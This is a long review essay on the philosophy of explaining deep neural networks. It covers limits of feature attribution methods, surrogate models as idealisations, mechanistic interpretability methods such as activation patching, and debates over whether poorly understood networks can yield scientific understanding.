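In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study who should be eligible for cancer drug trials. They took a value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measure of survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show why such inferences are unsafe.

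Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients, which add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

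Even with one input, completeness alone can keep a score from showing how a small change would affect the prediction. Suppose one model predicts that x units of fertiliser will raise a crop's yield by x tonnes, and another predicts a rise of 4x − 3x² tonnes. Both predict a rise of one tonne for one unit compared with none, so any complete method gives fertiliser a score of 1 in both. But adding a little more would raise the predicted yield in the first model and lower it in the second, where the slope at x = 1 is −2.

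Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the case of interest and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. For any local behaviour and any score, they construct a model that has both. Suppose a farmer uses the score to guess whether more fertiliser would help. If a is the rate of correct guesses for the rising model on which the farmer does worst, and b is the same rate for falling models, then:

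a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the score can guarantee a better result.

This guarantee is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores revealed if an output was sensitive to a feature and which direction of change in the feature would raise the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method was much better than guessing on images.

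Scientists can often avoid the problem by testing the network directly. To find out whether more rain would help the plant, the botanist can change the rainfall input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model with a known limit on how steeply its output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, without false alarms.

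In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that Shapley values are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any size. Both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that it curves only slightly (for gradients) or is a shallow tree (for Shapley values).

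In the plant example, the gradient (0, 2) alone is compatible with almost any prediction even a short distance away. But if the botanist also knows that the function's curvature never exceeds 1 in any direction, the forecast 2x₂ can be off by at most h²/2 at a distance h from the original point.

Correlated inputs cause another problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect each model, stay the same when researchers retrain it, and put every input in order. If one trained model relies mostly on altitude and an equally good one relies mostly on temperature, any fixed order is wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable result but may leave altitude and temperature tied. Two networks may really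 rely on different inputs, so a ranking that changes between them can still explain each one correctly. The instability matters more when scientists want to use the ranking to learn about ponds.

### Too complicated or false

Better methods might solve some of these problems, but critics see another that would remain. An account that matches a deep network on every input seems as complicated as the network, so people can't understand it. A simpler account must differ from the network on some input, and is therefore false. It is not obvious how people could understand a network through either.

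Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a perfectly faithful explanation of a model could replace the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. Günther and colleagues quote Rudin's warning that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Also in 2019, Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter compared simplified explanations to scientific models, which are approximations that experts can use because they know roughly where the approximations fail. People who receive an explanation of a network often lack that knowledge. Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred explanations that describe what change to an input would have changed the decision.

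Those explanations have a similar weakness. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that they are uninformative without some assurance of stability if the model could be any continuous function. A patient might learn that a cholesterol level of 5.0 would have changed a prediction from high risk to low risk, but this doesn't guarantee that 4.9 would too.

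The dilemma has exceptions. Some networks have short exact descriptions, such as the small one that returns the distance between its two inputs. An account can also be incomplete without being false. It is exactly true that the plant model's gradient at (2, 0) is (0, 2), though this leaves out nearly everything about the function. The account becomes false only when someone uses 2x₂ to describe the whole function, or a region where it doesn't fit. The dilemma is therefore most serious for surrogates, and for users who draw broader conclusions from a score than it supports.

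### Surrogates as idealisations

The critics' argument, which Fleisher calls the "rationalization objection", is that a surrogate computes a different function from the original model and sometimes gives different answers, so it probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts this description of surrogates but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists learn a great deal from deliberately inaccurate models.

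The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the attraction between molecules. Another of Fleisher's examples concerns vampire bats, which feed blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Bats reproduce sexually, but assuming otherwise removes complications and makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

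Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies are useful because they make the account simple enough to grasp, mark some features as unimportant, and focus attention on the patterns people care about. For example, when LIME's simplified model gives most of a photograph zero weight and those areas are greyed out, people can see at once which parts mattered.

The comparison is weakest for features marked as unimportant. Biologists know that an infinite population is impossible, and physicists know when the attraction between molecules is too small to matter, but a LIME user cannot tell from a zero weight alone whether the feature matters elsewhere in the model. The plant's surrogate gives temperature a weight of zero, which is correct for small changes from (2, 0). With another 100 mm of rain, however, each extra degree would add 1 cm. A botanist who concluded that temperature was irrelevant would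 be wrongly generalising from one point to the whole model.

Fleisher says these benefits are only fallible signs of a good idealisation, and that simplicity alone shows little because a simple but false model is easy to invent. Fleisher also admits that LIME and Shapley values may disagree about which features matter. The argument shows that false accounts can provide understanding, but it does not show that most current ones do.

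### Toy models of other models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez is more doubtful about the comparison with idealisations. The paper focuses on global surrogates, which imitate a model over its whole range and are simple enough for non-experts. These resemble toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard, but a surrogate's target is another model rather than something in the world.

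Physicists often introduce an idealisation because a calculation is too hard, and hope to remove it later. A surrogate's simplifications can't be removed in this way, because adding back all the missing detail would turn it into the model it was meant to explain. Another kind of idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates do not do this either, because many equally accurate ones may use different features, and there is no known "ground truth" for choosing between them.

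The last claim is too strong. A surrogate is unusually easy to check, because researchers with access to the original model can compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's. Several surrogates may match those outputs equally well, but researchers can still reject the ones that don't match.

Páez concludes that a surrogate is valuable for what it enables particular people to do with the original model. It must approximate that model reasonably well, and user studies must show that people understand it. In one of Páez's examples, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest (a large collection of trees) that classified people's risk of diabetes. Participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez's other two main examples, rules for predicting strokes and for deciding whether to release defendants before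 trial, are weaker support because their makers trained them directly on data. They are therefore simple alternatives to complex models rather than explanations of them.

### Reasons at the level of human decisions

People often accept simplified explanations from one another. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. Someone could try to explain the ban with scans of the members' brains at crucial moments before the vote, but it would be much more useful to say that the council wanted to protect nearby recreational facilities. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can often predict a complex system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. For example, they can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

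Zerilli argues that machines that take over human decisions should normally meet the same standard of explanation as people. An explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example. LIME showed that their classifier, which distinguished wolves from huskies, relied on snow in the background. Someone who treats this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf can predict the classifier's mistakes and see that its reason is bad.

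An explanation may predict a model's outputs well, but that is weak evidence that it is true. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well even though the model never used race. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. A scientist trying to find out what the model relies on, though, would get the wrong answer from it.

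Zerilli's argument is mainly about whether decisions are justified, and Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations to repair, improve or more generally understand a system. Scientists often have these aims. Human explanations also set a low standard. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites studies in which experts' patterns of attention differed from the reasoning they reported. Oh concludes that reliable performance can justify relying on experts despite their imperfect explanations. This is a good argument for relying on a well-tested network, but it gives little reason to believe an explanation of how the network works.

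### Whether falsehoods can be part of understanding

All these replies assume that a false account can help people understand something, but philosophers disagree about how. Catherine Elgin holds that falsehoods can be part of understanding itself. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the description is "true enough" for many purposes. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". On this view, a chemist's understanding of gases can include the ideal gas.

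Insa Lawler argues that idealisations help scientists reach understanding without being part of it. On this view, scientists use false models to extract true information. For example, a chemist can use a model in which gas molecules don't attract each other to learn that attraction hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas. The chemist's understanding consists of truths like this one.

Elgin's view fits how scientists work, since they keep using idealised models in their reasoning and often couldn't list all the truths that would replace them. Lawler's view makes it easier to explain why a useful theory can still mislead people. Chemists made some correct predictions with the phlogiston theory, but on Lawler's view phlogiston was not part of any understanding they had.

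For the plant model, Elgin could count the formula 2x₂ as part of the botanist's understanding if the botanist used it only near (2, 0). Lawler would count only what the botanist correctly inferred from it, for instance that an extra 10 mm of rain would add about 0.2 cm. The two views differ little in practice, because both require the botanist to know where the formula stops working. Otherwise, the botanist cannot tell whether the formula is true enough or which truths to extract from it.

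### Telling good idealisations from misleading ones

Fleisher considers the worry that people cannot know whether a surrogate accurately describes a model they do not understand, and replies that scientists are in much the same position when they study bats or the climate. They judge their models of these things by how well the models predict and explain. Scientists with access to a network can test a surrogate more easily, since they can run the network on thousands of new cases in minutes.

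Scientists still have to choose carefully the cases on which they compare a surrogate with the original model. If a network classifies 2% of skin lesions as melanoma, a surrogate that labels every lesion benign agrees with it 98% of the time but reveals nothing about how the network detects melanoma. Artificial test cases can also mislead. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on realistic data but not on the kind of altered copies that LIME creates. LIME fitted its surrogates to those copies, so they did not reveal the discrimination.

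A doctor who receives only a printed explanation cannot run any of these tests and has to rely on what its makers report, such as the range of patients it covers, how often it differs from the network within that range, and which baseline they used. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable or robust the model is, since this can make an uninformative explanation informative. Oh similarly defends explanations that are true within stated limits, but excludes methods that do no better than random scores. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that this exclusion may rule out Shapley values for some of the tasks people use them for.

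A method's success in finding known faults in models is also useful evidence that it works. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so they knew what LIME ought to find. But a method that finds a planted fault may still miss an unknown one.

Physicists have better grounds for trusting the ideal gas law, because they can explain why attraction between molecules matters little in a thin gas and predict when it will start to matter. For most deep networks, nobody has a comparable theory of when a surrogate will fail, though an account of the network's internal parts might provide one.

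## Explaining a network by its parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network for parts that do recognisable jobs. A feature can mean either something the network responds to, such as a curve in a photograph, or the internal pattern that responds to it. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out one task. To check an account of a circuit, researchers change values inside the network and see whether the output changes as the account predicts.

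Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The team generated images that strongly activated each unit in the first five layers and sorted the units into families by what they responded to, as Kästner and Crook describe in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Then they traced the connections leading to the units that seemed to detect curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its plan can be described in one sentence. Units for small oriented edges feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors.

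To check that the units detected curves in general and not just particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The units still responded. One researcher also built a copy of the circuit by choosing every weight by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. The copy alone would prove little about how the original works, since networks that work differently can give the same outputs, but the team had also found the copy's design in the original's connections.

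### Copying a value from one run into another

Anyone can check an intervention by hand on the earlier two-unit network that returns 1 only when exactly one input is 1, a function known as XOR:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose someone proposes that the first unit counts the inputs that are 1, that the second is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and that the output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. With inputs (1, 1), the units have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 0. With (1, 0), the values are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. We can test the proposal by running the network on (1, 1) again, but replacing the second unit's value with the 0 from the other run. If the proposal is right, nothing is subtracted from the count and the output should rise to 2. It does, because 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

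Researchers call this activation patching. It can distinguish this network from the one that takes differences, which gives the same outputs:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Here the second unit is 0 on both (1, 1) and (1, 0), so copying its value across leaves the output at 0. The formula gives the answer for networks this small, but in a language model with billions of parameters, researchers have to make the change and observe the result. They also use ablation, which replaces a part's value with zero or an average, to test whether the network can work without that part.

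### Working parts and mere accompaniments

The new mechanists hold that the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon form a mechanism only when they are organised in the right way. To explain how blood circulates, for example, a biologist describes the heart's chambers and valves, what each does, and how they are arranged.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Scientists should be able to change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole. Damage to a rat's hippocampus makes it worse at learning a maze, and putting a healthy rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. The sound of a heartbeat passes only half the test, because exercise changes the sound but muffling it does not affect blood flow.

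The second unit of the first XOR network passes both halves of the test. Changing the inputs from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises its value from 0 to 1, and replacing its value changes the output. But networks also contain information that, like the heartbeat's sound, plays no part in producing the result. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on a language network with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. That network had learned nothing about reviews, so the probe must have used differences already present in the text. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found "activity" related to human emotions.

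### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should explain complex AI systems as biologists explain organisms, by identifying their parts and how those parts are organised. To make a system safe, people need to anticipate what it will do with new inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Such an account could show how the system works as a whole, whereas methods such as LIME only highlight what mattered for one prediction.

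One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Sticking a label that says "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and helps people predict similar ones. Highlighting the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

Following this advice would mean long, coordinated research projects instead of applying one method to each question. Researchers would break a task into sub-tasks, locate each in the network, rule out other explanations and try to rebuild the part, as Olah's team did. Kästner and Crook admit that this takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

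Proponents of explaining a network by its parts also answer several doubts about whether it can succeed. A network with 175 billion parameters is too large to study one parameter at a time, but the same patterns recur. InceptionV1, for instance, has similar curve detectors for different orientations. If people lack concepts for what they find, they can invent them, as biologists do. Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain, but a network is easier to study because researchers can measure and change every value in it. These are good reasons to try, but the curve circuit in InceptionV1 is weaker evidence that anyone will explain a whole system, because it covers one sub-task in the early layers of a network with several million parameters.

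### Choosing between accounts of the parts

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the idea that every network has one true set of parts. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a long list. With a longer list, one feature may split into several. A feature for dogs, for example, might become separate features for terriers and spaniels. Researchers often treat this splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which description is the true one. The best description of a network depends on whether people want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

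They also want researchers to study a network's behaviour more closely, especially its failures and unusual cases, because these give clues to the mechanism. They want researchers to distinguish the internal pattern that represents something from the thing it represents, since "feature" can mean either.

Such advice has already affected experiments. Some researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement was true and described the results as a language model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that a state is not a belief unless the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then assembled new datasets and altered the model's internal values to see whether its outputs changed. Williams and colleagues recommend making such exchanges routine, for example by placing philosophers in AI laboratories and having both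 departments supervise students.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers criteria for choosing between rival explanations, such as the inconsistent but apparently valid mechanisms that two teams proposed for the same task. A mechanistic explanation must first refer to real entities in the model, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. Researchers should then prefer explanations with virtues such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new cases, and the ability to explain many observations with the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think these virtues make an explanation more likely to be true.

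Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit increases:

log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability E gives to the observed data, and k(E) measures E's complexity. The account of the first XOR network as "the count minus twice the signal" is hard to vary. Changing "twice" to "three times" doesn't simplify the account and makes it predict −1 instead of 0 for the inputs (1, 1).

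By these criteria, current work on circuits does well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study each circuit separately and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for such laws and for parts that serve many tasks. They also favour compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee how accurate it is. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1. Without an explanation, proving that the network is always right would require checking all 1,048,576 combinations. If an explanation shows that the first layer passes on only how many inputs are 1, then 21 cases are enough. Better explanations allow shorter proofs, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

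The virtues will not always settle which explanation is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity that can rank explanations differently, and they call the choice of measure an open problem.

### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's own standards single out one explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

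Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else, and found 85. For each one, they counted the ways of reading its units as logic gates that fitted the units' values. These readings depend on where one divides a unit's values into "off" and "on". In the two-unit XOR network, for example, the first unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Dividing between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is 1. Dividing between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the OR reading works, because under the AND reading both units are off for (0, 0) and (1, 0), which need different outputs. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 working readings each, or 45,543 in total.

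They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They tested these places by swapping values, as in activation patching. They found 159 places that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match by the second method, and none did by the first. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

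Some of these explanations are compatible. A network may contain two circuits that can each produce the same behavior on their own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to deal with it. An explanation based on either circuit is then correct unless it claims to describe the only mechanism. Different readings of a unit can also both be partly right. A unit that counts its active inputs carries the information for both OR and AND, but an observer who may use only logic gates has to label it as one or the other. Some of the 45,543 readings may come from that restriction.

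Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues themselves point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a similar view, Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that a good theory only has to get the observable facts right. On this view, researchers can use features to predict and control a network without claiming that those features are its real concepts.

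This reply works only if the rival explanations agree about the results of whatever people want to do. Suppose an engineer removes a circuit to stop an unwanted behaviour. The removal may change nothing if a second circuit can produce the same behaviour. Researchers have seen networks compensate for damage in this way and call it the hydra effect. The engineer's explanation would then be a correct description of one sufficient circuit but useless for stopping the behaviour. Williams and colleagues' pluralism does not remove the difficulty, because it allows different descriptions for different purposes, whereas Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose fixed.

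### Whether a mathematical object can have causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, raises a different objection, that networks are not the kind of thing that has causes. A trained network is a mathematical function and also software, which Buijsman regards as a specification that many machines can carry out. A faulty chip can make one run go wrong without changing the specification. Buijsman concludes that explanations of a network are not strictly causal, because the causes are in the chip and not in the function.

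Buijsman still leaves room for explanations by parts. The output still depends on the inputs and the parameters, because different ones could have given a different output. Changes to a network satisfy the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an intervention if "depends on" replaces "causes" in it. Similarly, mechanists could speak of operations instead of activities.

It is unclear what such dependence means in mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Some philosophers therefore appeal to impossible worlds. Activation patching doesn't need them. The output of the first XOR network is a − 2b, where a and b are the values of its two units, and the patched run calculates this for a = 2 and b = 0. No input produces that pair of values, but the formula still gives an output of 2.

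The direction of explanation is a harder problem. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around. Mathematical dependence, however, often runs both ways, since people can sometimes work out a network's inputs from its outputs. Buijsman answers that any machine running the network has to calculate the earlier steps first.

As Buijsman accepts, that answer takes the direction of explanation from causes in real computers, so the causal view seems to need only a small correction. Researchers who patch a value change something in a running machine. Kästner and Crook mention an old idea that computer science is partly an experimental science, and experiments on networks fit that idea well. Räz points out that scientific explanations can also be structural, statistical or mathematical, so a circuit explanation would be no worse for being non-causal. Under either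 view, the patched network returns 2 and researchers learn the same thing about its second unit.

### Checking circuits in a language model

Much of the recent work on validating circuits uses a single task and GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task made of 26 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones.

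Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that passing a test does not by itself show that researchers have found the cause of a behaviour. Activation patching assumes, for instance, that the copied value does not switch on a normally inactive pathway. The patched XOR network was in a state that no input produces, and similar states in a large network could have unexpected effects. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section stating such assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers found the same, but it is weaker evidence because the coders worked mainly from titles and abstracts.

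A circuit can also match a model's successes without explaining its failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared Wang's circuit and three circuits found by automated methods with the full model. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Errors are so rare that these mismatches barely lower overall agreement. In one test, the model was wrong on only 225 of 26,000 prompts.

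Wang's circuit reproduced 32 of those 225 errors. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted components, each an attention head at a particular place in the sentence, the circuit reproduced 169 of the errors, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Errors are often close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, but on this task the original circuit still matched the model less often on errors than on equally close correct answers. It therefore seems to describe how the model gets answers right but omit much of what causes its errors.

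Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about this task. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and main location in the model. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

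Some of this disagreement arises because the settings include different measures of success, which test different things. But using a single measure reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The methods find something real about the model, but they aren't reliable enough for one analysis to establish where a behaviour comes from. Mahale studied only one model and one task, though *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that circuits can change substantially when researchers swap in equivalent examples.

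These results suggest that researchers should report how a circuit changes with the settings and test it on the model's errors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes new data, comparisons with random baselines and repeated runs. Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanisms they already know. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues assembled 84 partly artificial circuits with descriptions of 163 components, and had AI agents propose and test an explanation of each component. The agents produced useful explanations, but Khan and colleagues still call reliable validation "the key obstacle".

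## Using a poorly understood model to understand nature

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a deep network to understand nature before anyone has found and checked its circuits. If they had to wait for that, hardly any of them could use one today. On Sullivan's view, opacity keeps people from understanding the network itself, but the main obstacle to understanding a disease or a storm with it is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target phenomenon.

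The argument has four premises.

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon with a model without knowing how the model carries out its task, as long as they know at a high level what it does.
2. They know this much about deep networks.
3. Three networks that are equally opaque provide very different amounts of understanding.
4. What differs among the three is the evidence linking each one to its target phenomenon.

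Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, and not opacity, is the main obstacle.

### Details that make no difference

The first premise rests on two examples. One is a program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 7, written 7!, is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. The program can multiply upwards from 1, keeping a running total. It can also treat 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down to 1, and do the multiplying on the way back. If a climate model needs factorials, climate scientists do not have to know which routine it uses. Sullivan calls such a routine an implementation black box, because people know what it does but not how.

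The other example is Schelling's checkerboard, where coins stand for people and empty squares for vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and the moves continue until every coin stays put. Nobody can foresee where a particular coin will stop, but the coins end up segregated, whether the model is run on a checkerboard, a Go board or a computer.

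Schelling's model of segregation at first lacked evidence that people's preferences affect where they move. Studies from the early 1990s provided some. If those studies had instead shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any actual city, however well people understood its rules.

Sullivan sets a limit to this tolerance. If people knew only that scattered dots go into Schelling's model and clustered dots come out, they could not use it to explain segregation, because they would not know that preferences had anything to do with the result. For the second premise, Sullivan therefore has to show that deep networks are not black boxes to this extreme. Sullivan points out that their designers choose the layers and the training method and know how to test the result, and that saliency maps give some indication of what a trained network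 relies on.

### Three networks and their links

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained a neural network, Deep Patient, to predict diseases from the medical records of more than 700,000 patients. They used 76,214 of those patients to test its predictions of 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It improved accuracy by 15%, but one of its makers admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

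The network predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, though this should have been easy. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the number of tests in a patient's record is a poor guide to the patient's risk. For other diseases, the network's predictions may partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan therefore thinks the network shows that records can predict disease and suggests correlations worth studying, but does not yet explain why people fall ill.

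The second network is a 2017 classifier that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, better than dermatologists do according to its makers. Sullivan considers it as opaque as deep patient but much better linked to its target, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Its training photographs showed mostly white skin, which Sullivan treats as a limit on which people the network can help doctors understand.

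In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the third network to infer sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, its area under the ROC curve was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Other research also counts against the theory. The network predicts well, but Sullivan denies that it gives anyone an understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

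The melanoma case supports Sullivan less than it appears to. A mole's colour and outline are effects of the cancer, so the network uses effects to identify their cause, much as one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow. The network can help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy, which is one of Sullivan's own examples. But however strong the link between how a mole looks and whether it is cancerous, the network does not explain why the mole became cancerous.

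### Whether the comparison shows that opacity is harmless

Räz and Beisbart answered Sullivan in 2022. They accept that a model needs a good link to its target, but reject the further claim that scientists need not understand networks better than they do now. Sullivan's three cases cannot establish that claim, because they differ in their links but are equally opaque. Comparing them may show that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity is unimportant.

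A better test would compare two models with equally good links, one opaque and one not. The dispute about aftershocks comes close, since a two-parameter formula matched a deep network. The formula shows directly which measure of stress is associated with aftershocks. Seismologists could get the same information from the network only by comparing its predictions with simple stress measures, which is a way of interpreting it. So in this case, the less opaque model made it easier to learn something about earthquakes.

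### Known rules and learned ones

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials, because people know the factorial function and do not know the function a network computes. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Researchers usually train such a network on 60,000 labelled images and test it on another 10,000, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. If every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is:

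2^(28 × 28) = 2^784 ≈ 10^236

A computer labelling a trillion images a second since the Big Bang would have labelled fewer than 10^30 by now. Only a tiny fraction of the possible images look like digits, but Räz and Beisbart note that even these are far too many to label by hand.

People know the factorial function, despite its infinitely many inputs, because one short rule gives the output for every input. The main objection is therefore that they have no such rule for which images show a 7, rather than that the number of possible inputs is huge. They also have no rule for what the trained network computes, which differs from the correct answers wherever the network makes a mistake. People can at least check any single digit classification by looking at the image, but they can't check a prediction that a patient will develop schizophrenia by looking at the medical record.

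Schelling's model differs from a network in a similar way. Schelling chose the rules, and they express a simple story about people who move away when their group is clearly in the minority. Scientists can use that story to reason about what the model will do, even though they cannot foresee each person's path. Training sets a network's rules, which involve too many parameters for anyone to summarise, so scientists do not know what rule the network follows.

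### Success for the wrong reasons

The objection to the second premise is that scientists know less about networks at a high level than Sullivan supposes. Saliency maps concern one input at a time and are not always reliable. Knowing in general how networks are trained does not explain why they succeed either. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that image networks can memorise shuffled labels. Such networks could presumably memorise the correct labels too, and would then fail on new pictures, yet networks trained on correct labels do well on new pictures. Traditional theory uses a model's flexibility to predict how well it will generalise, but the networks are equally flexible whether the labels are shuffled or correct, so the theory cannot explain the difference.

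Räz and Beisbart argue that if nobody knows why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons. Their example is the pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients. They hope that better theory will help. If mathematicians could prove a limit on a network's worst-case error rate, scientists could be more confident that it does not depend on misleading correlations.

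Such a proof would not have helped with the pneumonia model. Asthma patients did survive more often, so the model could have kept predicting correctly as long as patients received the same treatment. To see the mistake, doctors needed knowledge about the world, namely how hospitals treat asthma, which supports Sullivan. But they also needed to know something about the model, because they could ask about asthma only after learning that the model associated it with better survival.

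Sullivan could classify all such mistakes as link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them for any input, means understanding the network itself. They conclude that the two kinds of ignorance are not independent, since reducing link uncertainty usually teaches scientists something about the model, and understanding the model can strengthen the link. The pneumonia case supports this conclusion better than it supports their hope for a theorem.

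### What kind of understanding is at stake

Räz and Beisbart find three achievements in Sullivan's cases that might count as understanding: accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and leads for further research. They consider all three valuable but too far from an explanation of what actually happens. They conclude that Sullivan's claim is plausible for objectual understanding, since a network can reveal how things in a subject are connected, but false for explanatory understanding, which Sullivan seems to have in mind.

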